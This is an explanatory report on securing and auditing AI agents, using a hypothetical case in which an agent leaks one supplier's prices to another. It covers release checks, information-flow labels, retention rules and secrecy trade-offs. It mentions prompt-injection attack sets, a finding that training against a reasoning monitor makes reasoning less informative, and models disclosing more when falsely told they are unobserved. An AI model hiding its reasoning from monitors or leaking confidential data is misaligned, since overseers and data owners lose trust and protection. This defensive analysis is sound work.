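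A credential proxy can make matters worse if it attaches credentials to whatever the agent requests. Thakker warns in the Help Net Security interview that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it, so the proxy needs its own limits on which destinations each agent may reach. In the supplier case, the strongest remedy is to tie the agent's rights to whoever will receive the answer. While the agent works on supplier B's email, it would hold a token only for files that supplier B may see. It could still misunderstand the request, but it would have none of supplier A's data to send.

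Chains of agents make this harder. Suppose the supplier agent passes the work to a planning agent, which asks a reporting agent for figures. RFC 8693 allows the actor claim to nest earlier actors, so the final token can list the whole chain. However, the service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the subject and the latest actor, and treat the earlier actors as information. If the reporting agent can read supplier A's prices, the file store cannot use the nested claims to refuse the request, even though the request began with an agent that could not read those prices.

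The authorisation server has to narrow the rights at each exchange, so that an agent can never pass on more authority than it holds. Ordinary code can check this easily, because it only has to confirm that the rights in the new token are a subset of those in the old one. NIST notes that people working on another specification, Transaction Tokens, are looking at how to carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents. Forwarding the first token to every agent is simpler because it avoids the extra exchanges, but it gives each agent the full authority and a thief more places to steal the token.

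The record can also omit steps that led to a request. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log lists the second agent as the caller but omits that the first agent started the task and that the second chose the add-on while it was running. An auditor relying on this log would investigate the wrong agent.

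### What NIST has asked and published

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. In a concept paper published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for public comment and made no recommendations. One of their questions, central to the case for narrow rights, was how a company can give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

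The distributor has this problem every morning, because the next supplier may want a forecast, a delivery date or a technical drawing. An agent with rights to all three will have more access than it needs for most tasks, while one that starts with none and asks for access as it goes will send employees a stream of requests. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise called Progent, in which a language model drafts rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, including for tasks that nobody foresaw. Ordinary code enforces the rules, and any expansion of the agent's privileges requires approval.

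Booth and colleagues also ask whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is a separate question from whether the user may see each source. On human authority, they ask how an agent can prove that it is allowed to perform a specific action, how to link its identity to that of the person who approves its work, and how to trace an action back to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. The project covers agents that work inside a company, on systems the company controls. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, so it would not cover an agent that supplier B used to write its emails.

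Comments closed on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk by one of its authors. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, says that a summary of the comments is available and that the centre now accepts feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in place of AI.)

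The August blog post drew on those comments and argued that companies are repeating old mistakes, including shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad rights. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The company should keep what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try, and record its actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

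According to that summary, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and access decisions by fixed rules together. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for identity standards, described a similar gap in its answer to a separate NIST request for information. It said that people expect fine-grained control, but the identity infrastructure is still maturing.

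### The release check, step by step

Narrow access rights limit what the agent can disclose, but the agent needs some confidential data to do its work. A release check addresses what the agent then does with that data. A typical check has five steps.

1. **Intercept.** The harness, or a gateway behind it, holds the tool call before it runs. At this point the email to supplier B exists only as a draft.
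2. **Classify.** Code extracts the recipient, the text and any attachments, and determines what kind of data they contain. It might look for a column headed "price", or compare each number with supplier A's price list.
3. **Apply the rule.** The code compares this result with the company's policy, for example that no message to one supplier may contain another's prices.
4. **Allow, block or escalate.** A clear case passes or fails, and a doubtful one goes to an employee.
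5. **Record.** The check logs the draft or its hash, the data it found, the rule and its version, the decision and any approval.

The distributor's check failed at the second step because it looked only for a price column. A comparison with the price list would have caught the exact figures in the summary sentence, but it would have missed them if they had been rounded.

Interception works only if it covers every route by which data can leave. An agent can also release data through a calendar invitation, a website form or the wording of a web search. If the model provider runs the search on its own servers, the company's harness cannot hold the query for checking before it runs, so the distributor would have to disable that tool or keep confidential data out of the model's input.

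A written instruction cannot replace a check in code. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that agents load at startup, which found that 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. The model might follow those rules, but the harness would not stop it from breaking them. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks, the ready-made software that companies use to build agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the values in each call. A distributor that kept the defaults could control whether its agent had an email tool, but not whom the agent emailed or what it disclosed.

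### How well Aegis performed

Aegis is a release check for tool calls in general. It intercepts each call before the software carries it out, extracts all the text from the call's arguments, looks for signs of risk and applies rules the company can configure. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Nian and colleagues report that it works with 14 agent frameworks and gives the following results.

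| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 curated attacks in seven risk categories | All blocked before they took effect |
| 500 benign tool calls | 1.2% wrongly flagged |
| Delay over 1,000 consecutive calls | 8.3 ms median, with 99% under about 23 ms |

The result on attacks is weak evidence because the set contains only 48 attacks and the researchers chose them. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, catching all of them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a check that misses about 6% of attacks. Attackers who knew the rules would also adapt to them. More importantly for the distributor, the set covers prompt injection, unauthorised tool use and data theft, whereas the supplier case involved no attack.

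The false-positive rate comes from six flagged calls out of 500. If each of the distributor's 2,000 daily requests produced one outgoing message, the same rate would hold up 24 legitimate messages a day, which a small team could review. But the benign calls were database queries, file reads, requests to other software and text processing. Emails to suppliers are full of prices and quantities, so a check for such data may stop many more of them.

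Aegis also signs each record and links it to the previous one, and it logs approvals and blocks as separate events, so an auditor could see that the second draft followed a blocked one. Its records are less useful for establishing responsibility, because they show which component made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation that led to it.

### Labels that follow the data

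A check that reads only the outgoing text has to recognise confidential data in whatever form the model gives it. Information-flow control avoids this by tracking where the data came from. The harness labels each piece of data and carries the label through every step, and the check examines the label instead of the wording.

FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses two kinds of label. Confidentiality is either low (L, public) or high (H, secret), and integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Supplier B's email would be (U, L) if its content were public, and the purchasing sheet would be (T, H). When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule. If z derives from x and y, then

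ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔ is the join, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A reply that draws on the email and the sheet would therefore be (U, H), both untrusted and secret.

Two levels of secrecy are not enough for the distributor, because supplier A's prices are no secret from supplier A. A label can instead list who may read the data, and the join then keeps only the readers common to both lists:

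- supplier B's forecast: {distributor, supplier B};
- the purchasing sheet: {distributor, supplier A};
- a draft based on both: {distributor}.

The rule allows a message only if the recipient is on the message's list. Supplier B is not on the draft's list, so the harness blocks the message whether the prices are in a column, in a sentence or rounded to the nearest euro. Ordinary code can therefore enforce the distributor's price rule, which applies "in any wording".

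This works by treating everything the model writes after reading the sheet as if it came from the sheet, because the harness cannot inspect the model's internal workings. It would therefore also block a harmless reply confirming a delivery date. FIDES reduces this problem with variables. The harness can store the sheet under a name and give the model only that name, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents. Because the model has not read the sheet, later messages keep their less restrictive labels. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the agent cannot base an action on such contents without further secure processing.

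The same caution causes trouble in long tasks. Shah and Kathrotia note that when the harness compacts many messages into one summary, a single untrusted message makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Labels must also survive every rewrite, including when memories are merged and sources are easily lost. In one shared memory they cite, blocking the measured leaks required recording the source of 75% to 90% of the data.

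Somebody also has to label the files correctly. If an employee pastes supplier A's prices into a file marked for supplier B, the harness will enforce the wrong label. The distributor will sometimes want to release information that its labels forbid, such as an average price across ten suppliers. An employee or a separate rule then has to remove the restriction, and an auditor should examine each removal closely.

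### When no rule settles the matter

A release check without labels is weakest against paraphrase. Checks by ordinary code had a similar weakness in Shah and Kathrotia's test, where the only faults they missed were instructions lost through paraphrase. A message such as "Anything above four euros will lose you the order" may tell supplier B what it wants to know without quoting any figure from the price sheet. Labels catch this message, provided that the harness has recorded that the agent read the sheet.

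Labels do not catch facts that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. Suppose the forecast puts total demand for a part at 10,000 units and an order history shows that the distributor will buy 6,000 of them from supplier B. Supplier B is allowed to see both figures, so the join of their labels also allows it to read a message that contains both. But if the distributor's only other supplier for the part is supplier A, supplier B can subtract and learn that supplier A will deliver 4,000. Even careful tracking of labels will not reveal this problem.

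The distributor could add a rule against telling either supplier the total demand for a part that has only two suppliers. Ordinary code could enforce the rule, but someone has to think of it first. The facts may also leave in separate messages a month apart, or supplier B may already know one of them from its own order book. A check that examines one message at a time doesn't take earlier messages into account. Rules can cover several steps, but they depend on a good record. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, researchers applied such rules to existing agent logs. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of benign runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

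Another option is to have a model judge whether a message is appropriate. In the *CI-Work* benchmark by Fu and colleagues, the agents had to make this judgment themselves, and every model sometimes disclosed sensitive material to outsiders. A separate model that only reviews might do better because it doesn't have to finish the task, but reviewing is also difficult. On a safety benchmark for coding agents that Shah and Kathrotia cite, off-the-shelf models found at most 49% of the violations in the coding and terminal runs they reviewed. Finding those violations is different from judging whether to share a price, so the result shows only that a second model can't be relied on to catch every problem.

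Two systems described in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) rely less on the model. Agent-Sentry compares each run with patterns from legitimate past runs, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends only the ambiguous cases to a model. It stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of benign runs through. At that rate, it would stop about 98 of the distributor's legitimate requests each day. The other system limits the detail in outgoing information to what the task requires. Supplier B needs to know how many units to deliver and when, so the reply could leave out total demand. The survey reports that this approach substantially reduced successful attacks across hundreds of simulations without harming the agents' work. It would also have prevented the subtraction, even if nobody at the distributor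 had noticed that the two figures were dangerous together.

The remaining cases go to people, and speakers at the MeriTalk conference disagreed about how much people can handle. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be involved, while Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff for it and preferred restricted rights with continuous monitoring. NIST warns that people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. The distributor can send reviewers fewer requests by escalating only messages that draw on another supplier's data or add to what a supplier already knows. To detect whether a message adds to what a supplier knows, the release check needs a record of everything the company has told that supplier, and this record would itself be worth stealing.

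## The case for keeping few records

A record of everything the distributor has told its suppliers puts in one place information that the company otherwise keeps in a file store, a mail system and a purchasing database, each with its own access rights. A complete log of the agent's work holds even more, including supplier A's prices, supplier B's forecast and every question a buyer typed. Some of the people who can read the log may have no right to open the original files.

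The main advocates of keeping few records are privacy officers, employee representatives and litigators. They can accept that a company must audit its agent and still insist that the company have a reason for each record it keeps.

### A purpose for every record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(c) requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, as quoted in *Data Protection Principles* by Malta's regulator, the IDPC. Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* explains that Article 5(1)(e) allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* states that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve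 the purpose by other means.

These rules conflict with the main argument for recording everything, which is that nobody knows in advance what an investigation will need. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, points out that nobody can set a storage period without a specified purpose. If the distributor keeps records "in case we need them", it has no date for deleting them, because that reason never expires. Helbing writes that the GDPR does allow storage that is in a sense precautionary, but under a rule for archiving, research and statistics, and an investigation into a leaked price is none of these.

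But the GDPR only limits what the distributor keeps about people, such as the sales contact who signed the email or the employee who approved the draft. It doesn't require the distributor to delete supplier A's prices. Investigating wrongful releases can be a specific purpose for keeping personal data, if the company writes it down and works out which fields it needs. Minimisation is therefore a much stronger objection to keeping everything indefinitely than to keeping detailed records for a few weeks.

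Stored text also creates work when people make requests about their personal data. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that companies must design an agent's memory so that people can see, correct and erase their data. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that such requests can extend to prompts and intermediate material. If supplier A's sales contact asks for everything the distributor holds about her, staff may have to search a year of drafts and summaries for her name. They would have far less to search if the distributor kept no content records.

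### The log as a record of the staff

The AEPD distinguishes a risk, which may never materialise, from what it calls a critical impact, which is certain. Recording all of a person's communications affects that person's rights even if nobody leaks the records, and a leak would be a further harm. This distinction matters to employee representatives because it means better security doesn't answer their objection.

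A complete log would show when the distributor's buyer starts work, how quickly she approves drafts, how many she rejects and what questions she asks. National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record* observes that employees now ask AI tools things they would once have asked a colleague or a lawyer. The AEPD warns that a company can combine memory, metadata and logs to build detailed profiles of its employees' behaviour, and that logging can become "hyper-surveillance" when it goes beyond what privacy and security require. The problem grows when several departments share a model. If the distributor uses one model for supplier emails, expenses and questions about sick leave, a log kept at the model would collect all three.

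However, some of the most intrusive log fields are also useful for oversight. Internal auditors need approval times to check whether reviewers read the drafts or just click to approve. The AEPD lists control over employees, to prevent abuse and bias, as one of the purposes of traceability. It recommends that companies log only the essentials, replace names with pseudonyms and set expiry dates for the records.

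The distributor could go further by giving its internal auditors monthly approval figures for each team and opening one person's record only to investigate a particular release. It could also bar managers from using the log in appraisals and enforce the ban with access rights. If employees have a works council, an elected body that represents them, the company should expect it to ask for such limits before logging starts.

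### What a court can demand

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. According to *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, courts generally treat AI prompts, outputs and conversation logs like any other electronic record. Discovery also covers records on a provider's servers if the company can retrieve them. If supplier A sued the distributor in the United States, supplier A's lawyers could ask for both drafts, the approval and any text the model generated about whether to leave the prices in. Another supplier could ask for the same log in a different dispute if it was relevant.

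The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how large such demands can become. According to OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper's first request, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. Katten reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI the same month to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI says it fought this demand and has since restored users' control over their chats.

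The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had asked to search the sample and produce only selected conversations, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). In March the magistrate judge told the company to produce 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

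The 20 million conversations probably would not have included any from the distributor's agent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business customers and companies that reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface. The case still supports the litigators' general point, since users who had no part in the dispute had their conversations handed over just because OpenAI had kept them.

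Legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, is unlikely to protect an agent's log. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents that a fraud defendant had produced with the public version of Anthropic's Claude to work out his defence. The judge found no privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The judge also denied work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

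Other courts have been more protective. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists decisions from Michigan and Colorado that shielded AI-assisted work by people who represented themselves. Courts in both states held that using an AI tool did not by itself waive the protection. Duane Morris, which represented a party in a Texas case, reports in *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) that the court there protected most of a party's ChatGPT conversations in June 2026 but imposed some disclosure duties.

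All these disputes involved material people had prepared for a legal fight. An agent that answers supplier emails is doing ordinary business, and Katten expects such use by non-lawyers to receive no protection when nobody anticipates litigation. A business account doesn't change this by itself, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026). *Client Insight* also reports that parties have quoted company AI chats in court as evidence of motive and intent. The distributor's staff should therefore speak to a lawyer before asking a chatbot whether they have broken supplier A's contract.

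Keeping too few records can also hurt a company in court. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, an expert witness's research assistant used GPT-4o to select documents for her to review. The foundation said nobody had stored the experimental prompts. In November 2026 a district judge upheld an order to disclose the prompts her team had used, because they formed part of the basis for her opinions. No complete record of them existed (Minerva26, *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, 2026). The distributor could have a similar problem if it wanted to prove that its release check had blocked the first draft but had kept no record of the block.

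### One place to steal from

A thief would learn more from a complete agent log than from the distributor's purchasing database. The database contains prices, while the log also contains forecasts, correspondence and the names of the people who handled this information, all sorted by task. The AEPD lists illicit access to activity logs as a separate threat. It also warns that insiders may breach confidentiality or reuse the logs for another purpose, such as adjusting a model.

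Jakubowski (2026), in *AI Security And Access Controls*, argues that stored prompts and outputs give attackers more to target and more to gain. He bases this on how much the logs contain, and names no breach that began in an AI log. Breaches in general are common. The AEPD calculates that people in Spain were each notified of four personal data breaches on average in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many involved logs.

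Jakubowski warns that a company with missing logs may be unable to answer a regulator or comply with a court order. He recommends short retention periods combined with detailed logs of which data people uploaded, where it is and who opened it. Such logs could work without containing the data.

### Zero data retention at the model provider

A distributor gains less from deleting its logs if its model provider keeps another copy. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider processes a request without storing the prompt or the answer. The AEPD recommends a policy of this kind for any component, such as a model, that serves several purposes. The component then records only where a request came from and what type it was. The company logs the content separately for each purpose, so sick-leave questions and supplier emails would no longer end up in the same log.

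"Zero" can have exceptions, which depend on the contract. The distributor should ask whether the provider may keep:

- text that it suspects of breaking its rules of use;
- text that a law or a court order requires it to preserve;
- files or conversation history that a particular feature needs between requests.

Gunderson Dettmer also advises companies to check the terms on model training, human review, subcontractors and notice of demands from governments or other third parties. The last item deserves attention because the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI overrode the company's normal deletion.

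Zero retention at the provider makes the company's own choice of logging depth more important, because the company cannot later find out from the provider what the agent received. While the task is running, the harness has to save the model version, the instructions in force, the tool calls and any text the company wants to keep. If the provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the harness must also save that summary when it arrives, or it will be lost.

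### What an investigator loses without the text

A company that wants few records could keep only event records, or it could keep both event and action records but leave out content. The difference is large in the supplier case.

| Question | Event records only | Action records without content |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent open? | Something in the file store | The forecast, the order history and supplier A's price sheet |
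| Who received the message? | Unknown | Supplier B |
| Did a check intervene? | Unknown | The price rule blocked the first draft |
| Did the employee approve the version that went out? | Unknown | Yes, if both entries carry the same version number |
| Did the message contain supplier A's prices? | Unknown | Possibly; somebody has to read the sent email |
| What did the blocked draft contain? | Unknown | Data that matched the price rule, but not the wording |
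| Why did the prices stay in the summary? | Unknown | Unknown |

Action records are also much better for showing how far a problem has spread. Suppose the agent opened a price sheet during 60 of the day's 2,000 requests, and in 12 of those it wrote to a supplier other than the one whose prices it had read. With action records, security staff can find those 12 messages in the mail archive and read them. With event records alone, they would have to search all the mail the agent sent that day. The 12 would not include a reply based on a price the agent had saved in its memory the week before, so the action record should also list the memories the agent used.

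Recording an agent's actions but not the text it handles is the strongest form of the compromise between the two sides, because most of the investigator's questions are about conduct and most of the sensitive material is in the text. But action records can also expose sensitive information. A file name can reveal that a supplier is about to lose its contract. A search query is an argument of a tool call, so an employee's question about a colleague's illness could end up in the action record. The harness should treat free text in a query as content, even when it is short.

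### An illustrative retention schedule

The AEPD recommends strict deletion periods that differ by category of data. The periods below are examples, and any legal minimum takes priority over them. The distributor would set its own periods based on how long each purpose lasts.

| Record | Period | Purpose | Deletion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 24 months | Detect misuse of accounts and establish when the agent was active | Delete automatically each month, keeping only totals |
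| Action | 13 months | Investigate releases and let internal audit compare a full year | Delete the extra fields automatically, leaving the event record |
| Content | 60 days | Establish what a message or a blocked draft said | Delete the text automatically, leaving the action record |
| Reasoning | 14 days | Diagnose faults in the agent | Delete automatically unless staff have opened an investigation |

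Keeping content for 60 days would make sense if nearly all suppliers who complain do so within six weeks. If the distributor's complaints file showed that they usually take three months, 60 days would be too short. Reasoning records are kept for the shortest time because engineers normally need them soon after a fault and they can contain anything the agent has read.

Deletion can look like tampering. To avoid this, the distributor can store the details separately and keep only references and hashes in the tamper-evident log. It can also record the date of each deletion run, the type of record deleted and the number of entries. An auditor who finds a gap can then check whether the deletion schedule explains it.

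A litigation hold suspends deletion of records that may matter in a dispute. Companies should consider one as soon as they reasonably anticipate litigation, according to National Law Review. Katten recommends that the hold notice cover prompts, outputs and account settings in both consumer and business tools. Supplier A complained the day after the message went out, so all four types of record would still exist. The distributor's lawyers would hold everything connected with the message and any other reply that might contain supplier A's prices, while the rest of the log continued to expire on schedule. When the dispute ended, they would lift the hold, and the system would delete any records past their expiry date.

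Suppose instead that supplier A found out after 70 days. The reasoning record and the agent's copies of both drafts would be gone. The action record would still list the price sheet, the block, the second attempt and the approver, and the mail archive might still hold the message that went out. But the blocked draft would be lost for good, so the distributor could not show how much the agent had changed between the two versions.

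The schedule also has to cover other copies. Jakubowski warns of "shadow storage" in places such as agent memory, which companies often leave out of their data inventories. If the agent's memory still holds supplier A's prices after 60 days, deleting the content record has not removed them. If the mail archive keeps every sent message for six years, the shorter period protects the blocked drafts and the internal files the agent read, but not the sent emails.

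## The case for keeping an agent's decisions hidden

A retention schedule limits how far back the distributor's auditors can look, but some groups have reasons to keep parts of an agent's decisions hidden from the start. A vendor wants to keep its prompts from competitors, a security team wants to stop suppliers from learning how the release check works, and a negotiator wants to keep a price limit from the other side. Some economists add that close observation can make people perform worse.

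It helps to ask what each argument for secrecy would keep hidden, from whom, and for how long. The answers show whether the argument concerns the model's mechanism, the release criteria or the agent's conduct, and whether restricting access to a record would work as well as keeping no record.

### Trade secrets in models and prompts

If the distributor bought its agent from a vendor that spent a year refining the model's instructions, a competitor who saw them could copy them in minutes, and the vendor could not take them back. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the underlying problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. The owner of an idea has to reveal it to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. The paper argues that confidentiality agreements are an imperfect remedy because the owner has to notice the misuse, gather evidence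 and sue.

The vendor has good reason to hide how the model works, and the instructions it wrote for the model, from competitors and from customers who might pass them on. The secrecy needs to last only as long as it gives the vendor an advantage. That advantage may end when a new model needs different instructions.

None of this justifies hiding the agent's conduct from the distributor. The files the agent opened and the drafts it wrote contain the distributor's own data, and a competitor would learn little about the vendor's methods from a list of them. Content records are harder to share, because the harness sends the vendor's instructions and supplier B's email to the model together. The vendor could replace its instructions in the distributor's copy with a version number and a hash. An auditor could then see that the instructions had changed on the morning of the complaint. If the change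 looked important, an outside auditor bound to confidentiality could read the instructions, though a court might require the vendor to disclose more.

The vendor's case for hiding its agent's instructions is weaker if they also determine which data the agent may release. A vendor can reasonably hide how its agent words a reminder, but if it hides the rule for what counts as confidential, the distributor's compliance staff cannot tell which rule applies to their company's data.

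### Release criteria and the people who would game them

A supplier that knows the release check covers only price columns can get around it by asking for a prose summary. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, describes a similar problem at US mutual funds, which at the time had to publish a snapshot of their holdings every six months. Managers who knew the date could rearrange the portfolio just before and after it.

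The security team's argument for secrecy is mostly about the details of the agent's criteria. The distributor can tell every supplier that it doesn't share one supplier's data with another, while keeping its thresholds, word lists and spot-check timing secret. Its compliance staff and auditors still need the full rules.

How long the secrecy has to last depends on the rule. A check for price columns loses much of its value once a supplier learns of it, and suppliers can learn a lot from which of their requests the agent refuses. A rule based on labels, which blocks any message to supplier B that draws on supplier A's files, works just as well if supplier B knows about it. Secrecy is a poor permanent defence, but it can protect a weak rule while engineers build a better one.

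The risk that people will game the agent's checks is also a reason to keep records. If supplier B sends fifteen versions of the same odd request in a week, somebody is probably testing the check, though a single odd request may mean nothing. Security staff can see that pattern only if the harness recorded each request and its outcome.

### When observation helps and when it does harm

Economists usually call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. We call them the employer and the worker here to avoid confusion with software agents.

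Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. The worker dislikes both effort and risk. In one example, an employer pays a repairman according to how long a machine keeps running. The machine may break down because of a part he maintains or because of one he cannot control. If the employer can find out which part failed, she can reward his effort more accurately and penalize him less for bad luck, which can leave both better off.

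The general result is that an extra signal has value if it reveals anything about effort that the result alone does not. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the worker's effort. The signal is worthless only if the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

An employer who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y, because effort appears only in the second part, which doesn't contain y. Any other signal helps both sides, even a noisy one, if it costs nothing to collect and use. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider this the most robust result in the field. Holmstrom also notes that an employer can save money by checking the signal only after bad results, or at random. The distributor could do both by reading content records after a complaint and sampling a few on other days.

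*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making information easier to get can weaken incentives. Suppose an employer threatens to drop any contractor who misses a target. If she can easily discover that a contractor who missed it is competent and was merely unlucky, she will be tempted to keep him. He knows this, so he takes the threat less seriously and works less hard. An employer who cannot investigate has less reason to relent. *Fishing for excuses and performance evaluation* points out that when employers listen to explanations, workers also spend time preparing good excuses instead of doing the job.

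Prat finds that it helps an employer to observe a worker's results, but that observing the worker's actions can do harm when the worker wants to look able. His main example is abstract, but it fits an adviser who has to predict whether a supplier will fail, in a market where half of them do. Half of the advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a supplier that will fail but can only guess about a sound one, and a bad adviser guesses every time. Evidence that points to failure is therefore a sign of ability. An adviser with such evidence is good with probability 3/5, compared with 1/3 for an adviser whose evidence points the other way.

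If the employer sees only whether the prediction was right, the adviser does best by following the evidence and is right 5/8 of the time. If she also sees the prediction itself, predicting failure never makes the adviser look worse than predicting survival, whatever happens to the supplier. An adviser whose evidence points to survival therefore has a reason to predict failure anyway. The predictions no longer reliably reflect the evidence and are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which advisers are good.

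Observation can still help the employer. In the same example, if good advisers also recognise at least three-quarters of sound suppliers, the problem disappears and the employer gains from seeing the predictions. Prat's model also supports delay more than permanent secrecy, because the worker has less reason to conform if the employer sees the action together with its result. He cites Sweden, where citizens cannot obtain information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

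### Software without a career

The agent that answers supplier B earns no pay, has no reason to avoid effort and has no promotion to lose, so most of these assumptions fail for the software itself. The distributor cannot weaken a threat that the agent never responded to. The incentive part of Holmstrom's result no longer applies either, but engineers can still use information about conduct to find and repair faults. If the record does not affect behaviour, extra information harms the distributor only through the cost of keeping it and the risk of a leak.

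The people around the agent do have careers and contracts. Crémer's argument may apply to the vendor. If the vendor's contract requires a refund for every wrongful release, the distributor may get better work by enforcing that term than by hearing an explanation each time. Prat's argument may apply to the employee who approves drafts. If her manager watches every decision and blocking a message looks careful, she may start to block harmless messages. A monthly review that compares her decisions with what happened afterwards would give her less reason to do so. Both arguments concern when and how managers use the record, so the harness can keep writing it.

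Training is a model's closest equivalent to career incentives, because it changes the model according to how its output scores. Researchers reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. This is a reason to keep the monitor's results out of training, but not to stop recording the reasoning.

Models can also react to claims about who is watching. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer a potential buyer's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored how much they disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.303 to 0.445 when the prompt falsely claimed, without proof, that the conversation was in a secure environment. A harness can avoid this reaction by keeping records without mentioning them in the model's input.

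### A negotiation with two secret prices

Suppose the distributor wants to buy 6,000 units of a part from supplier B. It will pay at most €4.60 a unit, and supplier B will accept no less than €4.10. These limits are their reserve prices. Any price in between suits both companies, and they have a combined gain of €3,000 to divide. At €4.35, each would gain €1,500. If supplier B knew the distributor's limit, it could hold out for €4.59 and leave the distributor with a gain of only €60.

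If each company uses its own agent, the secrecy problem is manageable. The distributor can keep every record of its agent's work without showing any to supplier B. The main risk is that the agent reveals the limit. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The owner will accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal the minimum, or even that there is one. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take.

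An agent may reveal a confidential figure without stating it. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of negotiations between agents, a separate model grades leakage as none, partial or full, because a hint can do as much harm as the number itself. The pattern of offers may also reveal the figure. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent negotiating a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000, which the other side can infer from the agent's behaviour although no message contains it. Adding carefully chosen randomness to the offers made such inferences 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded.

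These findings give the distributor's auditor a reason to read the messages the distributor's agent sent. Supplier B has already received them, so showing them to the auditor reveals nothing new to supplier B. If the offers are partly random, the auditor also needs the random values to check that the agent followed its rule.

The hard case is a single agent that both companies trust with their negotiating limits. It can tell at once whether a deal is possible, which saves days of offers and bluffing, but neither company would use it if the other could read its records. Here the argument for secrecy extends to records of the agent's conduct, because its input and reasoning text may contain both limits. The secrecy may also have to last a long time, because if the companies negotiate every quarter, each could use the other's last limit to estimate its next one.

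Even a perfectly secret record may not protect the limits. If the agent always chooses the midpoint and both companies know it, the distributor can double the €4.35 price and subtract its own limit of €4.60 to get supplier B's limit of €4.10. If the agent instead picked a random price between the two limits, say €4.30, the distributor could be certain only that supplier B's limit was €4.30 or less. The companies could then publish the criteria without revealing their exact limits to each other.

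Each company's own auditor can still ask a good deal about such an agent, and an auditor appointed by both can check the rest.

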